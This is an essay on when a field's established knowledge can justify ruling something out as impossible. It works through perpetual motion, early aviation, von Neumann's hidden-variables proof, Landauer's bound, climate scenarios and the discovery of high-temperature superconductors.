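# When Can a Field's Established Knowledge Justify Rejecting a Claimed Possibility?

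## What does it mean to say that knowledge rules something out?

Scientists and engineers sometimes reject a claim without testing it because it seems to conflict with what they already know. Patent examiners reject designs for perpetual motion machines for this reason. Nineteenth-century physicists argued in the same way that the Earth could not be as old as geologists' theories required, as did geophysicists in the 1920s who argued that continents could not drift, and some researchers today who argue that a machine cannot be as intelligent as a person. An *exclusion argument* uses established knowledge to conclude that a claimed thing cannot exist, cannot happen, or cannot be built. Some exclusion arguments have stood for centuries, while others failed within the lifetimes of the people who made them.

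The claim that no machine can produce energy from nothing sounds similar to the claim, held in various forms by critics of aviation before 1903, that no engine will ever be light enough for flight. Both rule something out for every machine, without exception or time limit, but "impossible" means something different in each case.

### Kinds of impossibility

A thing is logically impossible if its description contradicts itself. Davis, in *Impossibility*, an entry in the wiki of a forum for AI safety research, gives the example of a square circle, which we can reject without any evidence about the world. A thing is physically impossible if its description is consistent but conflicts with a law of nature. Davis's example is a perpetual motion machine, which would violate the laws of thermodynamics. Technical impossibility is weaker, since the laws of nature allow the thing but nobody at a given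 date has the materials, methods or skill to make it. Economic impossibility is weaker still, since people could make the thing but only at a price that no one will pay. Making gold from other metals is economically impossible in this sense, because physicists have done it in particle accelerators but the gold was worth far less than the electricity they used.

Whatever is logically impossible is impossible in the other senses too, but the reverse is not true. Technical and economic verdicts apply only to a particular time, even if the speaker doesn't say so, because materials and prices change. The energy verdict is physical. The engine verdict is technical, but its supporters added the word "ever" and so treated it as permanent, like a physical law.

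Philosophers disagree about what physical possibility is. On the usual view, something is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, argues that this makes physical possibility a special case of logical possibility. The usual view counts even events that no physicist expects as possible, since the laws of mechanics allow all the air in a room to collect in one corner. John Norton, in *Empiricist possibility*, objects that much of the philosophical literature offers no empirically responsible account of what is possible in our world, and Gyenis argues that Norton's own notions come closer to the intuitions of practising physicists. Depending on the view, a verdict of physical impossibility may be a deduction from laws or an inductive judgement from evidence, which can be stronger or weaker.

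### Objective and epistemic possibility

Another distinction applies to all four kinds. *Objective possibility* is what the world itself allows, whether or not anyone knows it. *Epistemic possibility* is what is compatible with what a given person or field knows. In 1990 mathematicians did not know whether Fermat's last theorem was true, so a counterexample was epistemically possible for them. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that one had never been objectively possible.

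The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* covers several proposals for when a field's knowledge excludes a claim: when it contains the claim's denial, when it entails that denial, when it makes the claim sufficiently improbable, or when a person with that knowledge may properly dismiss the claim. The axioms of mathematics entailed Fermat's Last Theorem long before Wiles proved it, so on the entailment proposal a counterexample was already excluded in 1990, although nobody could have shown it. Entailment alone is therefore of little use in disputes between specialists, who need an exclusion that someone can show and others can check.

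Gregor Betz, a philosopher of science in Karlsruhe, argues in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016) that every judgement about objective possibility, which he calls "real possibility", relies on some body of fallible knowledge claims, K. On his account, to assert that S is really possible is to assert that S is consistent with K and that K is complete, meaning that it includes everything anyone could know about S. To assert that S is not really possible is to assert that S is inconsistent with K and that K is correct. A denial therefore does not require K to be complete. A field may know almost nothing about S and still be right to exclude it, provided that the field has one true principle with which S conflicts. If that principle is false, however, the rest of the field's knowledge does not justify the exclusion.

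"We know that it cannot" is a stronger statement than "we do not know how it could". The first means that, for every route to S, K shows that the route fails. The second means only that K does not show that any route succeeds. The second can therefore be true even when K leaves open whether some routes would work, including routes that nobody has thought of.

Possibility theory, a formal treatment of incomplete information, distinguishes "we know that it cannot" from "we do not know how it could." Curry (2019), a climatologist who applies the theory to worst-case climate scenarios, describes its two basic measures. The degree of possibility π(S) is 1 if nothing in K conflicts with S, and 0 if K excludes S. The degree of necessity N(S) measures how certain K makes S, and in the standard theory N(S) = 1 − π(not-S). "We know that it cannot" means π(S) = 0, so N(not-S) = 1. "We do not know how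 it could" is compatible with π(S) = π(not-S) = 1, in which case N(S) = N(not-S) = 0. This is complete ignorance, which has no direct counterpart in probability because the probabilities of S and not-S must sum to 1. Curry also points out that a high degree of possibility does not mean a high probability.

Davis warns against treating a hard problem as impossible merely because no solution is in sight, and holds that without a proof of insolubility we cannot be confident that nobody has overlooked an answer. The warning is sound, but proof is too strict a requirement in general, because strict proof belongs to mathematics. A long, competent search that finds nothing is also some evidence that there is nothing to find, especially if the searchers knew where to look. The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the search, and it applies only to the places people searched.

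### The scope of a verdict

Verdicts of impossibility also differ in scope. "Never" covers every method and every date, while "not by this method" leaves other methods open and "not within twenty years" leaves later dates open. For example, no chemical process turns lead into gold, because chemical reactions don't change atomic nuclei. A chemist who knew of two centuries of failed attempts had good grounds for that verdict. The same failures gave much weaker grounds for saying that nobody would ever make gold from another metal by any means, which turned out to be false.

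A verdict with a time limit is a forecast, which needs a different kind of support. No law of nature sets the date of an invention, so the forecaster must argue from how long comparable projects took, how many obstacles remain, and how fast people are clearing them. Karl Popper also argued that nobody can use scientific methods to predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, even in principle, because predicting a discovery in full would mean making it now. People can still judge that something is unlikely to arrive soon, but Popper's argument makes it hard to conclude from this that it will never arrive.

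Showing that something cannot be done within twenty years, or by a particular method, does not show that it can never be done. A speaker can therefore defend either narrow claim with good evidence and leave an audience believing the broad one. The engine verdict invited this confusion. Measurements of existing engines were good evidence about what an inventor could do with those engines, but the word "ever" extended the verdict well beyond what they showed.

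### The four premises of an exclusion argument

An exclusion argument that reaches an objective impossibility needs four premises, whether or not the speaker states them all:

1. The principle is true.
2. The principle holds under the relevant conditions.
3. The claimed thing, correctly described, falls under the principle.
4. No other route reaches the same result.

The second premise concerns the principle's *domain of validity*, the range of conditions in which people have tested a law or theory and can rely on it. Outside that range, the principle may be unreliable. The third premise is a matter of description and can be false even if the science is correct. The fourth is needed to conclude "never," but not to conclude only "not by this method."

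All four premises are well supported in the energy verdict. Its principle is the conservation of energy, for which the evidence is very strong, and physicists have tested it across a range that easily includes the conditions inside a workshop machine. The third premise needs some care. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox exhibited a clock that ran without winding and advertised it as a perpetual motion machine, but it took its energy from changes in atmospheric pressure, using a large mercury barometer. An observer who inferred from conservation of energy that the clock must soon stop would have been wrong, but only because they had treated it as cut off from its surroundings. The fourth premise holds because conservation of energy limits a machine's output whatever the mechanism inside, so there is no need to examine every possible arrangement of wheels and magnets.

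The engine verdict looks much worse. Its defensible part is that a flying machine of a given weight and shape needs a certain amount of power to stay in the air, and the available engines delivered too little power per kilogram of their own weight. Even if this was true of the engines people had measured, extending the verdict to all future engines requires a natural limit on power per kilogram, close to the values of the day, and nobody had shown that such a limit existed. So the second premise fails. The third is doubtful as well, because the power a machine needs depends on its wings, and someone with a poor theory of wings will overestimate it. The fourth fails outright, since a builder could switch from steam to petrol engines. The verdict may well have been correct if limited to the engines on sale in a particular year and to a machine of a particular weight and wing.

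If a principle limits the result itself, the fourth premise needs almost no further defence. If it limits only a method, the argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and the speaker has to defend a claim about every alternative, including those no one has yet imagined. Virmajoki (2022), in *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future*, gives a historical reason to distrust such claims. He draws on the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who argued that scientists have repeatedly been able to conceive of only one or a few theories that fitted their evidence well, and that later inquiry found radically different theories that the same evidence had supported equally well. Stanford's example is the move from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes', then Newton's, then today's.

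Stanford's induction concerns theories, and Virmajoki extends it to possible futures generally. Engineers who fail to foresee a new kind of engine are not in quite the same position as physicists who fail to foresee a new mechanics, but the extension seems reasonable because in both cases a list of known options is mistaken for a complete one. It supports caution about arguments that rule out options one at a time. It has less force against an argument that doesn't depend on a list, such as the one about energy, although a sceptic could use Stanford's original point to question that argument's first premise.

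### Existence proofs

Showing that something is possible can be much simpler than ruling it out, because one actual instance is enough. Such an instance is called an *existence proof*. Birds, for example, show that heavier-than-air flight is possible. (Mathematicians use the term differently, for a proof that some object exists.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* calls the underlying logic the actuality-to-possibility principle: if P is actually true, then P is possibly true. Anyone who has seen a sparrow fly can therefore conclude that an argument against all heavier-than-air flight has at least one false premise, without knowing which one.

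The difficulty is deciding what an instance is an instance *of*. A sparrow is heavier than air and flies, so it refutes "nothing heavier than air can fly." But it is also alive, feathered and very light, so it doesn't refute "no engine will ever be light enough to carry a person." The encyclopedia entry gives a simpler example of the same gap. Seeing an object in one place shows that it can be there, but not that it could have been somewhere it never was. That conclusion needs a further argument connecting the observed case to the unobserved one.

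*Modal inferences in science* (Hirvonen, Koskinen and Pättiniemi, 2021) identifies two ways in which scientists justify claims about what is possible. They reason from what they observe, or fail to observe, in the actual world and when they intervene in it, or they reason relative to a background theory. Observation shows that sparrows can fly, but inferring from this that aircraft can fly requires a theory of lift in which the shape and speed of a wing matter and feathers do not. Most exclusion arguments also rely on theory, because failed attempts alone, however many, do not show that something is impossible. An existence proof for a neighbouring kind of thing and an exclusion argument against the thing itself may therefore both depend on theory, and the theory used to decide whether the neighbour is relevantly similar deserves as much scrutiny as the principle that supposedly rules the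 thing out.

### Who carries the burden of proof

Many disputed claims have neither an existence proof in their favour nor a sound exclusion argument against them. *Underdetermination, Model-ensembles and Surprises* (Betz 2009) addresses this situation in climate policy, where governments must base decisions on a range of future scenarios and someone must choose which to include. It formulates two rules for choosing. Under *modal inductivism*, one should count as possible only what someone has positively shown to be possible, while under *modal falsificationism*, one should count as possible whatever nobody has excluded. In Curry's restatement, inductivism puts the burden of proof on the party that says something is possible, and falsificationism puts it on the party that denies it.

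Betz found inductivism at work in the third report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and called it "severely flawed". Inductivism leaves out surprises like the Antarctic ozone hole, which caught atmospheric scientists unprepared in the 1980s. Katzav gives a more recent example in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*. Around 2010, the leading climate models could produce a collapse within this century of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water northward. But they did so only if modellers assumed that about ten times as much fresh water entered the ocean as in the best estimates of what had caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how this limitation affected the models' predictions. A collapse was therefore neither established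 nor ruled out, and Katzav considers it irresponsible to rely on an assessment that ignores it.

Inductivism can cause even more difficulty for new inventions. Virmajoki discusses a "put-up-or-shut-up" argument from the philosophy of science, according to which talk of an alternative science remains speculation until someone constructs one. If we applied this demand to the future, we could justify a possibility only by bringing it about, and by then the question would have lost most of its interest. Inductivists need not go this far, since they can accept a demonstration that S is consistent with what we know, but we may be unable to demonstrate even this for a machine that nobody has designed.

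Falsificationism has the opposite defect, because the less a field knows, the less it can exclude and the more it must count as possible. Curry worries about a plethora of useless scenarios, and proposes checking every link in a scenario's storyline, as well as its outcome, against background knowledge. Katzav's objection is more fundamental. He rejects the standard reading, on which a proposition is epistemically possible as long as no one recognises that existing knowledge excludes it, and requires that a prediction count as possible only if it overlaps with what the climate system really has the potential to do. He therefore prefers to count as possible what is consistent with knowledge that approximates the basic way things are. This would remove possibilities that are included only because of ignorance. But somebody must then judge which parts of a field's knowledge are close enough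 to the truth, which restores some of the burden that falsificationism had removed.

Betz at first recommended falsificationism. In a conference paper of the same year, *Varieties of Possibility* (2009), and again in *What's the worst case?* (2010), he argued instead that the choice between the rules is a dilemma, which can be avoided by sorting claims about the future into three groups. A claim is a *verified* possibility if someone has shown that it is consistent with background knowledge, which is much weaker than showing that it will come true. It is *falsified* if someone has shown that it is false given that knowledge. It is *merely articulated* if people have stated it but nobody has shown either. An Atlantic collapse, as Katzav describes the evidence of 2010, would fall into this last group. The most extreme versions of a runaway greenhouse effect would count as falsified if the climate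 scientist James Hansen and his colleagues were right to conclude in 2013 that such versions can be robustly ruled out.

Betz acknowledges that the three standings call into question the standard rules of rational decision, which assume a single list of possible outcomes. A person who chooses the option with the least bad worst case, for example, must first decide whether merely articulated disasters count. Betz cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who observed that drawing the line between the possible and the impossible can influence a decision as much as the choice of decision rule.

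Labels can also shift the burden of proof unnoticed. Curry grades outcomes from "strongly verified" down to "impossible", and classes an outcome as "borderline impossible" if experts seriously disagree over whether it is possible. But we would expect such disagreement over any merely articulated possibility, and the label makes the outcome sound almost ruled out. Her own example shows how widely experts can disagree. In a survey of 90 experts on sea-level rise under strong warming, overall estimates resembled the IPCC's figure of around one metre, but six respondents saw at least a 17 per cent chance of a rise of more than two and a half metres.

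Both sides of a dispute over whether S is possible have a burden of proof. Someone who asserts that S is objectively possible must give an instance, or argue that S is consistent with what we know and that nothing still unknown rules it out. Someone who asserts that S is impossible must establish the four premises. The claim that no one has yet shown S to be possible needs far less support, and it is compatible with S being possible.

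## Which kinds of knowledge can exclude a possibility, and how do they fail?

The argument against perpetual motion rests on a general principle, and the argument against light engines rests on measurements of the engines of the day. Other arguments rest on a well-tested theory, a mathematical theorem, a physical limit far from present technology, or the fact that nobody has found a mechanism or an exception. We can rank these grounds by how much a speaker must still establish before the conclusion follows. General principles require the least, followed by tested theories, theorems and distant limits. The lack of a known mechanism or exception requires the most.

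These kinds of knowledge are not ranked by certainty. A mathematical theorem is more certain than any law of physics, but before it can exclude a real possibility, someone has to show that the real case satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Some famous arguments have failed at that step.

### General principles

Conservation of energy and the second law of thermodynamics rule out certain results, whatever method is used. The mathematician and historian of science Edmund Whittaker called such principles *postulates of impotence*. Crease (2007), in *No-way physics*, quotes him defining one as the conviction that "all attempts to do a certain thing, however made, are bound to fail". Crease's other examples include the ban on faster-than-light travel and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can determine both a particle's position and its momentum.

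Whittaker held that no finite number of experiments directly yields such a postulate, but McConnell (1958), in *Whittaker's Correlation of Physics and Philosophy*, reports that he also regarded the postulates as convictions formed from countless experiments. These views are compatible because experiments can support a general claim without entailing it. The support for conservation of energy is unusually broad. A violation anywhere in chemistry, biology or nuclear physics would have counted against the principle, and nobody has found one. The principle also follows mathematically, in a very wide class of theories, from the assumption that the laws of nature don't change with time. It therefore survived the move from Newton's mechanics to quantum mechanics, which makes it less vulnerable than most principles to Stanford's worry about theories that nobody has yet conceived.

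Jos Uffink, a philosopher of physics quoted at length in Kowalski's *Two meanings of "impossible"* (2003), distinguishes two readings of the second law. On one reading, a process is impossible if a given theory doesn't allow it. Max Planck and many other nineteenth-century physicists meant something stronger: nothing in the actual world can bring the process about, including forces that nobody has discovered. On Planck's reading, the second law constrains future theories as well as present ones. An argument that rules out every possible machine depends on this stronger reading, and the main reason to accept that reading is the breadth of the evidence.

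Arguments from general principles usually fail because people misdescribe the claimed thing, as they did with James Cox's clock. A modern heat pump can also seem to create energy, because it delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, but it takes the other two from the air or ground outside. People also often misstate the second law as "heat cannot pass from a colder body to a warmer one", which would make refrigerators impossible. The full statement is that heat cannot do so *without some other change*, and a refrigerator uses electricity to move the heat.

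A less familiar limit of the second law is that it is statistical. Brief reversals occur in a system of a few molecules, but they are too rare to matter in anything the size of an engine. James Clerk Maxwell explored this in a thought experiment about a tiny creature, later called Maxwell's demon, that operates a door between two halves of a box of gas. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so one side heats up while the other cools, apparently without any work. Crease observes that physicists who look for such loopholes often end up clarifying the principle, which in this case took about a century.

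### Well-tested theories inside their domain of validity

A theory gives more detailed predictions than a general principle, but it usually holds over a narrower range. Newton's law of gravity worked for planets, tides and cannonballs, but its equations didn't indicate where it would break down. Astronomers found that it failed for Mercury's orbit, which turns about 43 arcseconds more per century than the law predicts. Using such a theory to rule out a possibility therefore requires outside evidence that the theory holds in that case.

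The physicist Sean Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that modern physics has largely overcome this problem. Its theories are *effective field theories*, which describe particles and forces up to a chosen energy, the cutoff, and represent the influence of anything above it by correction terms. Each such theory therefore comes with its own domain of validity. The one that covers daily life is the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Carroll concludes that no undiscovered particle or force plays a part in everyday events. His argument runs as follows:

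1. The world is entirely physical, and at low energies an effective field theory describes it accurately. Carroll assumes this and does not try to prove it.
2. Everyday processes involve little energy per particle. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electron volts (eV), and even the nuclear fusion of deuterium and tritium releases only about 18 million. A generous upper limit for everyday life is 10⁹ eV.
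3. Particle accelerators have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ eV per particle, a hundred times higher.
4. Unknown physics above that energy can affect lower energies only through the correction terms, which shrink with the ratio of the process's energy to the cutoff. For a chemical bond this ratio is less than one in ten billion.
5. An unknown particle that noticeably affected ordinary matter would have shown up in accelerators. Quantum field theory links the process in which a particle scatters off an electron to the process in which an electron and its antiparticle annihilate and produce that particle. If one occurs, so does the other.
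6. An unknown force that noticeably affected ordinary objects would have shown up in laboratory measurements of the forces between them.

Experiments support the last two steps. Physicists at CERN measured the decay of the Z boson, a particle that would decay faster if there were more kinds of light particle for it to decay into. The result corresponded to 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino. Three are known, so the measurement rules out another light particle that interacts as strongly as a neutrino. Neutrinos themselves hardly affect us. Roughly 10²¹ pass through a person in a lifetime, and about one of them interacts with an atom in the body. Particles too heavy for present accelerators to produce could exist, but astronomical limits on dark matter imply at most about three per litre of space. Any new force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity. At a thousandth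 of a millimetre, the measurements allow a force a billion times stronger than gravity, but that is still only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

This is a strong argument against astrology, or against a hidden force that carries thoughts between brains, but it has much less bearing on technology. The Core Theory describes particles and the rules they follow, but knowing these isn't enough to know what every arrangement of particles can do, just as knowing the rules of chess isn't enough to know whether White can force a win. Carroll suggests that the last discovery in fundamental physics to find a technical use was the pion, in 1947, and that engineers have since relied on more sophisticated ways of handling known particles. Lasers, microprocessors and gene editing all came from known matter under known rules. Carroll's argument therefore counts against a device that needs a new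 force, but not against one that needs only a new arrangement of atoms. Anyone who wants to exclude that arrangement has to derive its impossibility from the theory, which is a separate and usually much harder task.

Discover's *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, a popular statement of the same claim, describes the basic rules of the everyday world as settled "once and for all" in the twentieth century. Carroll is more careful in the academic version, where he says that his argument is not an airtight proof. He says the claim could be false if some forces depend on the overall arrangement of matter, so that a brain produces them but a melon made of the same particles does not; if apparently random quantum events have hidden structure; or if there are non-physical influences. Each of these would mean that the framework assumed at the first step is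 wrong, and the theory's stated domain of validity is only as reliable as that framework.

*Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) raises a different objection, that the effective theory of quantum gravity gives no realistic account of spacetime even within its scope. This matters much less to an exclusion argument, which needs only the theory's predictions to be right, than to a philosopher who wants to know what exists. In most sciences the greater danger is still that the second premise is false and the principle doesn't hold under the relevant conditions, because theories of markets, metals or immune systems do not come with a cutoff that marks where they stop applying.

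### No-go theorems

A *no-go theorem* is a mathematical proof that no system satisfying stated assumptions can have a stated property. Such theorems are common in quantum physics. One published in 1932 was mathematically valid but did not rule out what people thought it did.

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Older physics used probabilities because details were unknown, such as the position and speed of each molecule in a gas. Some physicists hoped that quantum systems likewise had unseen properties, called *hidden variables*, that fixed every result in advance. The mathematician John von Neumann examined this idea in *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*.

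He considered an ensemble, a large collection of systems prepared in the same way, and wrote Exp(R) for the average result of measuring a quantity R on it. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, identify four assumptions. One is that every quantity has such an average. Two more match each physical quantity with a mathematical object called a Hermitian operator, in such a way that functions and sums of quantities match functions and sums of operators. The remaining assumption is additivity:

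Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S)

Von Neumann applied this even when no apparatus can measure R and S together, as with position and momentum. The proof then has four steps.

First, he broke each operator into elementary pieces and used additivity to sum their averages. This showed that the average of every operator R is Exp(R) = Tr(UR), where U is a single operator describing the ensemble and Tr, the trace, is the sum of an operator's diagonal entries.

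Next, he reasoned that if hidden variables fixed every result, physicists could in principle sort an ensemble into subensembles in which every measurement of any quantity R gave the same value. With no scatter, Exp(R²) would equal Exp(R)² within each subensemble.

He then applied this to yes-or-no questions such as "is the system in state φ?", scoring yes as 1 and no as 0. Squaring either score leaves it unchanged, so the average score p(φ) must equal its own square and can only be 0 or 1.

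Finally, the trace formula makes p(φ) change smoothly as one state is gradually turned into another. Since p can only be 0 or 1, it can't move smoothly between them, so it must be 0 for every state or 1 for every state. The values of p for a complete set of N mutually exclusive states would then sum to 0 or N. But they must sum to 1, because the system is always found in exactly one of those states. Ensembles without scatter therefore cannot exist, and von Neumann concluded that for hidden variables to exist, "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false".

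The weak point in von Neumann's proof is its assumption of additivity. The philosopher Grete Hermann identified it in 1935, and the physicist John Bell found it independently three decades later. Bell's *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966) called the essential axioms of this and similar proofs "unreasonable". Additivity holds for averages over ordinary quantum ensembles, but von Neumann also required it of the hypothetical subensembles, and no evidence supports that.

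Electron spin shows how averages can add up when individual values cannot. Measuring spin along any direction gives one of two results, which we can call +1 and −1. Suppose a physicist prepares electrons that always give +1 along direction x. Along y, at right angles to x, half of them give +1 and half −1, so the average is 0. Measuring the sum of the two quantities requires a separate apparatus, set along the diagonal between x and y, and gives either +√2 or −√2. Quantum mechanics predicts +√2 about 85.4 per cent of the time, which makes the average 1. This equals the sum of the separate averages, 1 + 0, but the individual values cannot add up in the same way, because two numbers that are each +1 or −1 can only sum to 2, 0 or −2.

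*John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) describes how Bell built a small model to make this point. In a simplified version, each electron has a hidden number λ, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A measurement at angle θ from x gives the positive result exactly when λ is below (1 + cos θ)/2. That threshold is 1 along x, 0.5 along y and 0.854 along the diagonal, so an electron with λ = 0.7 gives +1 along x, −1 along y and +√2 along the diagonal. Every result is fixed in advance and all the averages agree with quantum mechanics, but additivity fails for the individual electron because +1 and −1 do not add up to +√2. The model covers only a single spin, but that is enough to show that the additivity assumption is too strong.

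Whittaker himself made a related mistake, in an argument McConnell reports about polarised light meeting a Nicol prism. This crystal lets through a fraction cos²φ of the photons, where φ is the angle between the light's polarisation and the prism's. Whittaker reasoned that if a hidden parameter determined whether each photon passed, a fraction cos²φ of the photons must already have one value of it and the rest another. Since the photons have no relation to φ before they reach the prism, he concluded that no such parameter exists. But suppose the hidden parameter λ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a photon passes whenever its λ is below the threshold cos²φ. Then the right fraction gets through at any angle the experimenter chooses.

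A full counterexample appeared in 1952, when the physicist David Bohm developed an idea that Louis de Broglie had presented in the 1920s. In Bohm's theory, particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their motion. The theory reproduces the predictions of ordinary quantum mechanics, and Bell later wrote that in Bohm's papers he had seen the impossible done. *A Simplified Basis for Bell-Kochen-Specker Theorems* (2014) explains that the theory avoids the classic no-go theorems because the values it assigns to quantities other than position need not be among the possible measurement results. For example, Bohm's electron stands still in the lowest state of a hydrogen atom, but measuring its momentum gives a non-zero result because the measurement sets it moving.

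Historians and physicists still disagree about how much von Neumann claimed. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, argues that he meant to exclude only hidden variables that fit the operator framework of quantum mechanics. On this reading, additivity defines R + S when R and S can't be measured together, so it makes no sense to call it false. Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann's assumptions about operators already define the sum, so additivity is a real and unjustified restriction. Golub and Lamoreaux (2024), in *Hidden Variables*, also defend von Neumann, and blame part of the confusion on a translator who rendered *prüfen*, "to examine", as "to prove". They add that Bohm's theory makes no new testable predictions, which is why the physicist Wolfgang Pauli called it an uncashable check. That may be a good reason not to adopt the theory, but to refute a claim of impossibility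 it only has to reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics.

Mermin and Schack seem to be right about the logic, because the spin model keeps the operators and their sums and gives up additivity only where there was no evidence for it. Dieks has a better case about the history, since von Neumann also wrote more cautiously that hidden variables would require essential changes to the theory. The theorem is not a general proof against hidden variables on either reading, although many people used it as one. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored Hermann's refutation for nearly thirty years and went on citing the proof. Dieks disputes the suggestion that they were simply indoctrinated, and thinks her way of arguing was unlikely to attract their attention.

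Hermann also argued more broadly that a mathematical formalism's success in describing known connections in nature does not show that undiscovered ones have the same structure. To conclude that future research could never improve on quantum predictions, one would need a physical reason to expect the formalism to cover future discoveries too, and she didn't see how anyone could find one.

Better theorems followed. Bell required additivity only for quantities that one apparatus can measure together, and he could still rule out scatter-free subensembles for systems with at least three mutually exclusive states by using a different argument. He then questioned his own proof's assumption that the result for one quantity does not depend on which others are measured with it. Bohm's theory violates that assumption. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem in this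 field as a formal argument that certain physical assumptions jointly conflict with a theory's predictions, so at least one assumption must be rejected. The theorem alone is not enough to determine which one.

Particle physics offers a similar case. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under apparently mild assumptions, the symmetries of space and time can combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way. Their proof covered symmetries whose generators, such as R and S, obey commutation rules, which involve the difference RS − SR. In the 1970s physicists developed supersymmetry, which joins the two kinds of symmetry using some generators that obey rules about the sum RS + SR instead. The theorem remained valid, and other physicists soon extended it to classify the new symmetries. No experiment has found supersymmetry in nature, so the case shows only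 that the theorem didn't exclude it.

In both examples the mathematics was sound, but the third premise failed because the claimed thing did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorems that people cite against human-level AI need the same check. Assumptions that look like mere notation need particular attention because few people think to test them.

### Physical limits that are real but distant

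Some limits follow directly from general principles and have the same authority, but lie so far from present technology that they exclude very little that anyone proposes to build. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived one for computing. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. This reduces two possible states to one and lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy, and at temperature T this requires heat of at least

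E = kT ln 2

At 300 K, about room temperature, this gives (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

Landauer's bound also resolves the puzzle of Maxwell's demon. To sort molecules, the demon must record which ones are fast, and its memory eventually fills up. Charles Bennett showed that erasing the memory produces at least as much entropy as the sorting removed, so the second law still holds.

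Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound. Nvidia rates its B200 processor, which data centres use for AI, at roughly 1,000 watts and 2.25 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. That is about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 150 million times the bound for a single bit. This exaggerates the gap because one operation discards many bits. If we assume that each operation passes through about a thousand logic gates, each discarding one bit, the chip still uses around 150,000 times the minimum. Even if engineers halved the energy per operation every two and a half years, closing that gap would take more than forty years.

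Conventional chips would become unreliable before they reached Landauer's bound. A gate that represents a bit by a signal of energy E, and discards that energy at each step, has a thermal error rate of roughly e^(−E/kT). Keeping errors to one in 10²⁰ requires an E of about 46kT, or about 66 times Landauer's bound. By the same rough estimate, that leaves room for an improvement of about 2,300 times. But this limit applies only to gates that discard the signal energy, and engineers could in principle recover some of it.

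Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, not to computation in general. Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any computation without erasing anything, by recording its intermediate steps and later running them backwards. Nobody has built a practical general-purpose computer that works this way, but it is still wrong to claim that thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for every computation.

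A limit excludes more when the claim lies close to it. London and New York are about 5,570 kilometres apart, so no signal can travel between them in less than about 18.6 milliseconds, and a company that promised to send one in ten would be wrong whatever equipment it used. The speed of light and Landauer's bound are both very secure, but the claims they are used to reject lie at different distances from them. Someone who invokes a limit without giving that distance has not yet shown that the third premise holds.

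### Missing mechanisms and unbroken regularities

The weakest arguments for excluding a possibility rest on the absence of something, such as a known mechanism. Many geophysicists, for example, argued that continents could not drift because nobody knew how they could. The usual problem with this kind of argument is the fourth premise, since the known mechanisms may not be the only ones.

Superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance, show how the list can be incomplete. By the early 1980s physicists had a successful theory in which vibrations of a crystal bind its electrons into pairs. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted was 23 K, and many physicists expected a limit near 30 K. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Karl Alexander Müller found signs of superconductivity at about 35 K in a copper oxide, and within a year other researchers had reached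 93 K with a related compound. Physicists still don't agree on how copper oxides superconduct. The expected limit was wrong even for the known mechanism. In 2015 researchers found superconductivity at 203 K in a compound of hydrogen and sulphur under extreme pressure, and most physicists attribute it to crystal vibrations.

Lack of a known mechanism is therefore poor evidence against something when there is good evidence that it occurs. Kowalski uses this point to defend cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release heat in a tabletop cell, and says that critics who object to the missing theory should wait for one. He is right that a missing theory doesn't disprove the claim, but the critics can also cite established nuclear physics, which predicts that fusion on such a scale would produce detectable radiation.

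Failure to find a mechanism is much stronger evidence when someone can show that the list of possible mechanisms is complete. Carroll does this for forces between brains. Ordinary matter consists of only three kinds of particle, the electron, proton and neutron, so a new force could act on it in only a few ways, and experiments have placed tight limits on them. The conclusion then rests on a tested theory rather than on people's inability to think of a mechanism.

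The other version of the argument infers that a regularity can't have exceptions because nobody has ever seen one. An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, explains why this doesn't follow. An ice statue of the pirate Barbarossa may never form in the history of the universe, but no law of physics prevents someone from making one. The laws do limit how closely anyone can approximate a perpetual motion machine. We can't tell from a lack of exceptions alone whether the laws forbid something or it just hasn't happened.

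Chemistry had a regularity of this kind for more than sixty years. Noble gases such as xenon seemed to form no compounds, and textbooks explained this by their full outer shells of electrons. In 1933 two chemists tried to combine xenon with fluorine, which Linus Pauling had suggested might be possible, and reported failure. In 1962 Neil Bartlett noticed that platinum hexafluoride gas could pull an electron from an oxygen molecule, which takes about 12.1 eV, and that removing one from a xenon atom takes almost the same energy. He mixed platinum hexafluoride with xenon and obtained a solid xenon compound. Later that year other chemists made a compound of xenon and fluorine by heating the two together.

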